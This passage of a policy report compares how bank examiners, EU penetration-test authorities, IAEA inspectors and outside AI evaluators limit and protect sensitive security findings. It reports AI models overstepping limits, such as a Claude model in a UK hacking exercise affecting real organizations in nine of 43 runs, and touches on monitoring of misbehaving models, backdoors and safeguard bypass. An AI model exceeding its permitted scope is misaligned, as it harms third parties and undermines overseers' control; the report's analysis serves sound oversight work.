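The examiner cannot check what the bank says without seeing the full report. It might show that the testers rated the problem as critical, that the bank had put half the network off limits to them, or that nobody had tested the repair. An examiner could learn all this by reading the report on a screen at the bank, without taking a copy. Reading in place therefore preserves most of the examiner's ability to verify the bank's account, if the examiner chooses the pages and has enough time to read them.

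Comparing findings over time is harder because a different examiner may be responsible for the bank two years later. If the agency kept no record of the supplier account, the new examiner might not realize that a similar weakness had returned. The bank could show its old report again, but this would work only if the bank had to keep the report and could not change it. To detect changes, the examiner could keep a fingerprint of the file, like the short codes proposed earlier for signed security reports. The agency would then hold nothing useful to a spy but could still detect a substituted report.

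Regulators also compare banks with one another. In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) reported cyber and other technology weaknesses at 92 percent of lenders in its latest supervisory review. Nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). A supervisor could not produce such figures from memories of oral briefings, but a grade and a short general description of each bank would be enough, without the banks' network diagrams.

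An enforcement case needs the most evidence. If an agency fined the bank for ignoring the supplier account, the bank might say it never knew the weakness was critical. An examiner's notes of a conversation would do little to disprove that, but the testers' report, with its date and rating, could settle the matter. The agency could demand the report once the dispute began, though by then the bank would have a strong reason to look for a milder version. The agencies probably kept the power to take a copy for cases like this. A good record can also protect the bank, because a court or an inspector general can use it to check whether the examiner's conclusions were fair.

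Banks reasonably fear another breach like the one at the OCC, but they also benefit when examiners know less. A bank that decides which results are too dangerous to show may be tempted to withhold embarrassing ones too. The trade groups' position on succession plans suggests that they would restrict examiners' access broadly. They argue that the harm from a leaked plan outweighs "any examiner's need-to-know", although a hacker could do little with the name of the next chief executive.

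Financial firms are also trying to disclose less elsewhere. In June 2026, bank groups were asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop its rule on disclosing breaches (Pape, 2026, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*). The same groups wanted Congress to keep a law that lets companies share information about threats confidentially. This suggests they object more to publicity than to sharing information, which makes their opposition to confidential review by an examiner harder to justify.

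The groups have a good argument against routine uploads of test results and a weak one against letting examiners read them at the bank. If an AI developer withheld its red team results from an assessor, the assessor would have to trust the company it was supposed to check.

### Europe's threat-led tests

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team imitates attackers likely to target that firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a voluntary manual for firms and authorities carrying out the tests.

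The red team attacks the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the firm manages the test without telling the employees who defend the network. A public authority assigns a test manager, who reviews the plans and receives progress reports at least once a week.

European authorities can verify results in a way that an American examiner reading a finished report cannot. A test manager who had heard in week seven that the red team had reached the payment system would notice if the final report left that out. The authority can therefore rely less on keeping a detailed report afterwards, though it still receives several documents.

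| Document | Contents | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence report | Likely attackers, exposed passwords, possible ways into buildings | The report, for approval |
| Red team report | Attack routes that worked or failed, weaknesses, root causes | The report, or a version without sensitive information if the test manager asks for one |
| Test summary | Scope, attack methods, main findings | The summary, also without sensitive information on request |
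| Remediation plan | Each shortcoming, its cause, the planned repair and the expected completion | The plan |
| Attestation | Dates, functions tested, documents the authority examined | The authority issues it to the firm |

The red team must finish its report within four weeks of the end of the attack. "Sensitive information" includes anything an attacker could readily use against the firm's systems. The authority can ask to receive less information, whereas the American trade groups want banks to have that choice.

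The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) makes the tested firm responsible for keeping the red team report and sharing it with the test manager. At minimum, the firm must let the test manager read the entire report on its premises. The testers must keep a register of all copies and remove the firm's name from the report. A spy might still recognize the firm from a description of its network, but the register would help investigators identify which copies an intruder could have reached.

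The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) tells firms to leave detailed technical weaknesses out of the summary because they are "for the entity only". But the binding regulation requires the summary to list the weaknesses found and how critical they are. A firm can satisfy both by reporting, for example, a critical weakness in supplier access without naming the account or server.

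The remediation plan is a more serious gap in this protection. It must describe each shortcoming and say when the repair should be finished, and the regulation does not provide for a version that omits sensitive information. A firm could describe the faults in general terms, but supervisors need enough detail to check its progress. A spy who stole the plan from the authority would learn which weaknesses were still open and for roughly how long, much like the backup server entry in the invented file.

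If a firm operates in several EU states, authorities in other states that observe the test also receive its scope document, summary, remediation plan and attestation. The ECB, which oversees tests of the largest banks it supervises, may gather the remediation plans of many banks. Europe has therefore reduced the danger of holding many banks' documents in one place more for red team reports than for remediation plans.

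The rules also require testers to securely delete the passwords and encryption keys they captured, and prohibit them from disclosing results without authorization. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) adds that banks' contracts with testers should cover how long the testers keep data, how they destroy it and how they report a breach. An AI developer could include the same terms in a contract with its red team.

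### What the attestation leaves out

After the test, the authority issues an attestation that other authorities can rely on, so the firm may not have to repeat the test for each of them. The attestation gives the dates, the length of the attack phase and the business functions in scope, and lists the documents the authority examined. In the model text in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority confirms that the firm took part and that the test followed the rules.

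None of this shows whether the red team succeeded. The ECB designed the tests for learning, without a "pass or fail". A bank that stopped every attack could receive the same attestation as one that lost control of its payment system. The authority can refuse to issue an attestation if the test broke the rules, for example because the defenders knew about it in advance.

The document is safe to circulate because it contains so little, but it is easy to misread. Customers of an AI developer might take a similar attestation as proof that the developer's weights are well protected, but it would prove only that someone had tested the protection properly. Customers would learn much more from the counts of serious and repaired findings suggested earlier.

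### Proposals to share findings more widely

Examiners are learning to take fewer copies, but the FDIC and OCC have proposed letting banks show confidential supervisory information to more people. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) compares the two proposals. The FDIC published its proposal on June 30, two weeks before the joint statement, and the OCC published its own on August 5. Comments on both were due by October 5.

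Banks could share the information with certain service providers and merger partners without asking the agency each time. The FDIC would also allow disclosure to candidates who have been offered senior executive jobs, and the OCC would allow it to non-profit organizations such as trade groups. Outside recipients would generally have to sign a confidentiality agreement that bans them from passing the information on, and the agency could enforce it in court. The OCC would remove references in its rules to possible criminal prosecution for unauthorized disclosure, but the FDIC has not proposed a similar change.

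If examiners criticize software that a bank rents, the supplier may need to read the criticism to fix the fault. But each recipient gives spies another place to look for the findings, and a confidentiality agreement does not make the recipient's network harder to break into. A bank could reduce the risk by sending each supplier only the findings about that supplier's product.

The OCC's proposal could also weaken the promise of notice within 72 hours, which covers only confidential supervisory information. The agency wrote that documents a bank creates for its own business do not become confidential supervisory information merely because the bank shares them with the OCC. Read literally, this might mean that the OCC need not warn a bank within 72 hours if someone steals the bank's own penetration test report from the agency. The OCC may not intend this, since it lists such reports among the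 most sensitive material it handles, but a bank could not enforce a broader reading that covers them. An AI developer can avoid the same gap if its contract requires notice for the documents it supplies as well as for the assessor's findings.

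## How nuclear inspectors handle secret facility designs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has offered since the 1970s to read states' sensitive documents on site. US bank examiners agreed on a similar common approach for banks only in 2026. IAEA inspectors visit plants whose owners fear spying and sometimes bombing, and some inspectors come from countries the owners consider hostile.

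### Limits on what the agency collects

The standard terms are in INFCIRC/153, a model agreement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. It covers states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. For a building, that means the features that matter for tracking nuclear material. Inspectors need to know where uranium enters and leaves and where they can measure it, but they may not need the design of every machine in between.

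A state that considers some design information especially sensitive can ask the agency to examine it on the state's own premises, so the documents don't have to go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The state must keep them available on its premises, so an inspector who returns two years later can ask for the same drawing. This partly solves the problem of seeing a document again later, which bank examiners also face. Inspectors also compare drawings with the building, which makes it harder for a state to substitute a false drawing. A security assessor could similarly check a network diagram against the live network.

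The International Atomic Energy Agency may give specific information about a state's inspections only to staff who need it and to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 governments. The agency can publish summaries if the board and the states concerned agree.

These rules restrict copying and circulation more than they restrict what inspectors see. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can authorize an agency representative to see classified information. The NRC's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* then requires a company to show the representative any classified material relevant to the visit. The American trade groups' advice that banks not share penetration test results externally could be much more restrictive.

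### Managed access

In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. It was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a collection of treaty documents. States that accept the protocol must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a visit, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site. The protocol helps inspectors find hidden nuclear work, but it also gives the agency site maps from many countries, which makes it a more attractive target.

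States can protect sensitive areas through managed access. If a state asks, the agency must agree to arrangements that keep inspectors from learning commercial secrets, details of a site's physical protection or information that would help someone build a weapon. The state might cover a machine, switch off a screen or lead the inspectors along an agreed route. The arrangements must still let the agency provide "credible assurance" that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

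When a factory owner covers a machine that makes a secret component, inspectors can still measure radiation in the hall and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. If the cover could hide enrichment equipment, they can insist on another way to rule that out.

Managed access works well when inspectors are looking for something other than the secret. An AI developer could hide its training methods, its customers' data and its encryption keys from a security assessor. The assessor needs to know only who can use the keys and how. The developer could also replace employees' names with numbers for much of the work. But it could not hide the network layout or the gaps in its monitoring, because the assessor has to judge them.

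### The right to refuse an inspector

The agency needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there, though under the Additional Protocol three months without an objection counts as consent. If the state objects, the agency must propose someone else. A state can therefore keep out a person it suspects of spying without proving anything. Under INFCIRC/153, however, the agency's director general can take repeated refusals to the board if they impede inspections.

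Iran has also used this right for political reasons. In a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said it had rejected certain inspectors in response to a move by three European governments on the agency's board. It argued that it could not be expected to trust inspectors from those countries, and that 125 others remained in the agency's Iran office. The agency complained that Iran had undermined inspections by removing experienced people. Having many other inspectors does not resolve that complaint, because a newcomer may not notice what has changed in a plant.

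An AI developer has good reason to reject a tester with ties to a foreign government or a competitor. But it might also be tempted to reject the tester who found the most weaknesses last year. The nuclear rules suggest a reasonable compromise. The developer could object without giving a reason, but someone outside the company would review repeated objections.

### Information barriers

Inspectors sometimes need to check an object whose measurements must stay secret. The radiation from a nuclear warhead, for example, can reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the object but shows only whether it passed. Inside a closed box, a detector measures the radiation and a computer compares the result with limits that both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The computer then turns on a green or red light.

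The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. The devices were intended for warheads and material from weapons programs, while at ordinary civilian plants inspectors read their own instruments.

The warhead's owner fears that the box will secretly record the measurement, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

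Assessors could use a similar device to answer a few questions about the security of model weights. A sealed program could read the traffic counters and report whether the developer had stayed below its yearly limit on outgoing data, without revealing the total. The parties would have to agree on the question in advance, because an assessor who could keep changing the threshold could halve the range of possible values with each answer. Ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range.

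A more serious weakness is that the program checks only what someone thought to specify. It might correctly report that traffic through the approved connection was below the limit while data left through an old backup line that nobody had included in the check. Developers hire red teams largely to find oversights like this.

Even a one-word answer can be sensitive. A spy who stole a list of fifty controls, each marked "yes" or "no", would know which of the developer's defenses to attack first without learning how they worked.

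### The 2012 leak from an old server

In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo posted contact details for more than 100 scientists associated with the IAEA, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). The group urged the scientists to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear program. Its message vaguely threatened those who refused, according to an expert blog post, Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012). Parastoo is a Persian word, but the name is weak evidence of who the hackers were or whether a government supported them.

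The agency confirmed that someone had stolen the information from an old server, which it had shut down some time before. Its staff had been trying to remove a possible vulnerability in the server before the theft, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). But Arms Control Wonk reported that nobody had wiped the data. As with CISA's records on chemical plants, the information was still within an intruder's reach after there was no need to keep it there.

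The hackers also claimed to have confidential IAEA information. According to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis thought the data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy. He said the experts whose addresses leaked had nothing to do with inspections. If he was right, the theft exposed those experts but not facility designs.

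### Pages taken from Fordow

On May 14, 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant built inside a mountain. They took some pages of its design information back to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's workspace at the plant. The agency returned the pages on May 26 and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. It described the episode in its September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

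In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow. In August, Iran told the agency that the two inspectors involved had violated the safeguards agreement and that it would no longer accept them. The agency called this unjustified. It acknowledged that the pages described part of the plant's interior, but said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and denied any breach of confidentiality.

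Both sides agree that the pages left the plant. No public evidence shows that anyone outside the agency saw them or that they helped the attackers. But the agency would find it hard to prove that nobody copied them during those 12 days, and Iran had little reason to trust its assurances after the bombing.

The inspectors apparently forgot to put some papers back, which defeated the purpose of reviewing them on site. An AI developer could reduce this risk by numbering the pages and counting them before the assessor leaves, or by showing documents only on a fixed screen. It would still have to check the assessor's notes, which might contain the same details.

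### Accusations in both directions

In a confidential report of May 31, 2025, the agency also accused Iran of collecting and analyzing highly confidential agency documents, and said it had "conclusive evidence", according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the matter dated back a few years and denied that the documents were originally Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency. Iran called the accusation slander and said the agency had offered no proof.

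The evidence does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The motive is easy to understand, because a government that read the inspectors' files could learn which sites they suspected and prepare its answers. An AI developer might likewise want to see its red team's plans before a test, so an assessor needs to protect its working papers from clients as well as spies.

On June 10, 2025, Iran's Fars news agency, citing an unnamed Iranian intelligence source, claimed that secret Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, Fars also claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that Iran released some of the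 documents. The Jerusalem Post described the releases as an attempt to discredit IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and said Iran might have obtained the material by hacking.

Grossi gave some support to Iran's claim that it held Israeli nuclear documents. He said the information seemed to concern the Soreq research center, which the IAEA monitors, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. His statement does not show that the IAEA passed anything to Israel. Even if Israel had copies of Iran's letters, its spies could have stolen them from Iran or from the IAEA. The IAEA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the Fars claims.

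Iran accused the IAEA of revealing information that made the June attacks possible, according to Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025). In November 2026, Iran's atomic energy chief was still accusing Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Neither accusation has been proved.

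Iran has a stronger case when it complains about leaks to the press. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the Associated Press saw a confidential report on Iran on November 13, 2026, the same day that the agency circulated it to member states. Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry called such leaks intentional and blamed them on American and European pressure, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear who leaked the report, since many governments receive copies. The agency's quarterly reports mostly describe inspections and quantities of uranium, which would be much less useful to an attacker than building plans. An assessor that has to report to several bodies could likewise send them only information that the developer could tolerate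 seeing in a newspaper.

The minimum-information rule also does not limit what the agency receives from other governments. In discussing an earlier leak to the Associated Press, Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that the agency had come to rely heavily on this information and warned that careless handling would damage the agency's credibility. An assessor that receives intelligence about threats to an AI developer would have a similar problem, because its files would contain a government's secrets as well as the developer's.

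### Counting uranium and judging defenses

Nuclear inspectors can often do without a plant's most sensitive details because their central task is to account for a physical material. They compare what the records say should be there with what they measure:

unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

Under INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of an inspection is a statement of how much nuclear material is unaccounted for, with a margin of error. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 104.7 kilograms, then 0.3 are unaccounted for. If the measurements could be off by half a kilogram, that difference is not evidence of theft. Another inspector can check the figures without knowing how the plant's machines work.

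A security assessor has no comparable total to report. One developer might fail because a backup server runs outdated software, which an update could fix. Another might fail because one administrator can copy the weights alone, and fixing that might require changing how its staff work. Neither developer would learn what to repair from a "no", so the assessor has to give the developer the reasons, though it can leave them out of an attestation for customers.

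The reasons for a verdict also matter when a developer disputes it. Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium again, but an assessor who concludes that an intruder could reach the model weights through a supplier's account has to show the route. If the developer has closed the account by then, the assessor may be unable to demonstrate the route again.

Time is a problem for both kinds of inspector, but they can't use all the same remedies. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Even with these, it aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect within a month that a state has diverted roughly enough for a bomb. In November 2025, after five months without access to Iran's stock, it reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. The November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the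 Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the attacks began.

Seals could help protect the hardware that holds model weights by showing whether someone had opened a server, but they would not reveal that an employee had changed its software over the network. A developer may make many such changes in a week, and any of them could open a path to the weights that did not exist when the assessor visited. The assessor would have to repeat the relevant tests, and would need enough of a record to identify them.

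## What outside evaluators of AI developers hold

AI developers let outsiders examine their models, and a few of these outsiders work in developers' offices. Most evaluators study what a model can do, which they can learn without knowing how the developer guards its weights. Some also read a developer's unpublished account of its own weaknesses. Researchers have also proposed that auditors check developers' security directly.

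### Model testers and company auditors

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names six of the main bodies. The study comes from RUSI, a British defense and security think tank.

| Body | Main work | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Assessed 30 models from 2023 to 2025 | Models |
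| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body | Tests models before release under voluntary agreements, with a focus on national security since 2025 | Models |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own | Models |
| Irregular | Specializes in cybersecurity evaluations | Models |
| METR, a non-profit | Tests how well models carry out substantial tasks, and reviews developers' risk reports | Models and companies' risk assessments |
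| AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Works on auditing for safety and security | Companies' practices |

A model tester usually sends prompts to the model over the internet and studies the answers. This work doesn't require a network diagram or a list of the people who can access the weights, so a spy who stole the tester's files might learn little about the developer's defenses.

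An outside tester often needs access to a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. A spy who stole the tester's login could use that version, for example to hack other organizations, without copying the weights.

In 2026 such versions caused problems during testing. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, then its standard practice but no longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other cases, in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's test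 environment let them reach the internet. None of these cases involved an intruder breaking into an evaluator, but a misconfiguration that lets a model reach the internet might also give a spy access to the test environment.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers have no agreed way to describe how much an evaluator may see. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap. The table follows the fuller description by Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the scheme.

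| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers | Basic documentation |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | The evaluator also sees some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and can train the model further | Training methods, safeguards and test results |
| AL3 ("white-box") | The evaluator has full access to the weights and the model's internal workings | Comprehensive documents, including design decisions, internal findings and security architecture |

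AL3 therefore gives one evaluator both things a weight thief needs, the weights and a description of how the developer protects them. Few tests require both. Someone studying whether a model could help design a weapon may need to look inside the model, but doesn't need to know about the building's access controls. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model and information about it as separate questions, so a developer could grant AL3 access to the model without sharing the security documents.

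Current access is often far below AL3, and evaluators may have little time to use it. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that letting an outsider learn even the general outline of a developer's security architecture creates a risk. An evaluator with several clients might also accidentally carry what it learned at one developer to another. They consider a leak unlikely and think safeguards from other industries can probably contain the risk. Their suggestions include accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the evaluator's role requires, logs of every file opened, and on-site reading rooms.

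Those other industries have a less comforting record. Charnock and colleagues cite the OCC, the US bank regulator, among other bodies for such practices, but a reading room could not have protected the sensitive material in OCC staff mailboxes.

### RUSI's map of the risks

The RUSI study examines more broadly what could go wrong when outsiders get access. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, officials and staff of frontier developers. They sorted the risks into seven categories and listed controls for most of them.

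| Risk | What happens | Technical controls (developer) | Procedures and contract terms (shared, except as marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Sealed computing environments that block exports | Rules on storing and destroying transcripts |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access limited to the task | Review of query patterns (developer alone); ban on collecting answers to train an imitation |
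| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor | None listed separately | None listed separately |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the model's safeguards | Isolated environments for further training | Time limits on red team access |
| Accidental exposure | Someone releases information by mistake | Tools that detect outgoing data | Security training; duty to report incidents |
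| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Physical security keys | Security check of the evaluator before access begins; notice of breaches |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the evaluation ends | Automatic expiry | Checklists for ending access |

The missing controls for model manipulation are surprising, because the study rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Isolated environments for further training, which the study lists under safety bypass, would cover part of the gap.

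Hurel and colleagues rated eight kinds of access against each risk in an "Access–Risk Matrix". A "high" rating means the access is a primary means of the attack, which would be much harder without it. Evaluation data and results rank among the safest kinds of access overall, but the study rates them "high" for accidental exposure because a leak would reveal sensitive findings and methods.

The matrix has no row for documents about security architecture, even though the study's description of AL3 includes them. The nearest row covers computing infrastructure, such as server designs and network specifications. Hurel and colleagues rate this access "high" for stolen logins and for logins that outlast the evaluation, but "medium" for model theft. The "medium" rating is probably too low for a full security assessment, which would describe the network layout and the gaps in monitoring together.

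The study includes an example of model weights leaking through outside access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without restricting what they could do with the files, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend it, although the upload itself was presumably deliberate.

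The study makes the developer responsible for every technical control, divides most of the rest between developer and evaluator, and assigns nothing to the evaluator alone. This is reasonable for controls on the developer's own systems, but a developer can't require a physical security key for an evaluator's mailbox or see what its staff keep on their laptops. For that reason, the security check before access begins might be the most useful item in the table, though Hurel and colleagues don't say what it should examine.

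Google supported the study, and frontier developers took part in the workshops. Hurel and colleagues say that their views are not necessarily Google's, and their table assigns most of the technical work to developers, which doesn't obviously favor them. A more serious limit is that the study covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, which have suffered most of the known breaches of assessors. Hurel and colleagues also warn that their ratings are indicative and that some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because developers and evaluators have disclosed few incidents.

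### A proposal to audit developers' security

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders examine whole companies as well as their models. The audits would cover four areas: information security (including model theft), deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, and wider social effects such as addiction. In each area, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

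An auditor checking a lab's claim that only forty people can reach its model weights would need to see the access list. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. These differ from RAND's security levels, which describe how strong the defenses are.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier developers |
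| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance, which could include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To rule out deception about weight security, an auditor would need more than the documents the company had chosen, and would probably have to inspect live systems and logs. Auditors would therefore learn the most about how to steal the weights from the most trustworthy audits.

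Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the danger by showing some information only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share. This method resembles the information barriers designed for nuclear warheads and has some of the same weaknesses, since the developer might rig the system and a summary might miss an unexpected fault.

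Other parts of the proposal would create more copies and connections. The full report would go to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, while the public would receive a summary or redacted version. After the first report, auditors would use automated monitoring to notice changes in how systems are configured, and would withdraw any conclusion whose assumptions no longer held. This is sensible, but a permanent connection between auditor and developer would let an intruder at the auditor watch the developer's defenses change, and possibly break into the developer's systems. The developer could instead run the monitoring on its own machines and send the auditor only an alert when something needs another look.

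Brundage and colleagues also call for a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and could reasonably make good security a condition of keeping it. It would need to inspect auditors without collecting their findings about clients, or it would become another place that holds every developer's weaknesses.

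The contributors include staff of AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, which might gain work if audits became common. That is a reason for some caution about their optimism, though they acknowledge that the two upper levels are not yet achievable.

### What METR has seen at Anthropic

METR already reads material that developers keep from the public. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). METR also considered Anthropic's security and monitoring safeguards in its review.

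That October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) went further into unpublished weaknesses. The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend), mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they had also read the internal version of the risk report, and examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

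The reviewers therefore knew something about gaps in Anthropic's monitoring that outsiders did not. This monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving AI models, so the examples would probably be of little use to a human intruder trying to reach the weights. They could still help a spy who wanted to misuse AI agents already running inside the company, by showing what kind of behavior might go unnoticed.

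Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later assessment, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so their stated purpose was to keep secrets from competitors rather than to hide security flaws.

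METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can tell where the argument rests on hidden evidence, although they can't check that evidence. But redaction doesn't protect the evaluator's own copy. A fact that Anthropic removes from a published review may remain in METR's notes, and METR's staff will remember it.

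Where METR keeps its notes matters more now that it has greater access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. This arrangement resembles the firm-controlled access that financial trade groups want for bank examiners. If the team's notes also stay on Anthropic's machines, a spy who broke into METR's own network would find much less.

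For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluator METR received a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risks were low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR, Amazon has joined a similar pilot, and METR also works with governments as a partner of AISI and an adviser to the European AI Office. An intruder might therefore find several developers' secrets in METR's files, even if none of them concerned the developers' security measures.

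Conversely, one developer may work with several evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others. Each evaluator needs its own protection, and the developer should decide separately what each may see.

### METR's security and two attacks on it

METR (2026) published a description of its own safeguards in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organization. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what the model writes, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff training includes practice answering awkward questions. METR warns staff that confirming it has no access to one model can let a listener work out by elimination which models it can access. It also warns them against putting secrets in the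 names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms.

METR requires phishing-resistant logins and mostly accepts them only from approved devices. This should make it harder for an intruder to enroll a phone, as intruders did at FireEye and the European Medicines Agency. METR also limits which programs can run on its computers, tests and audits its security at least once a year, and gets ongoing feedback from outside experts. These measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, in which an outside auditor reports on the design of an organization's controls at a particular date but does not test whether they worked over the following months.

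METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app with a flaw that silently switched off the login check. This left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked an agent for the key it used to reach its AI model, and added another key to the server to be able to return later. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

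The stolen key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. But METR took a long time to notice the theft because its experiments normally use a lot of computing and the free credits had no spending limit. An attacker using a key to an unreleased model might have been just as hard to notice. The theft also shows the weak point in RUSI's division of responsibility, since the developer could not have stopped METR's researcher from putting a key on a personal server. METR has since tightened its rules on this.

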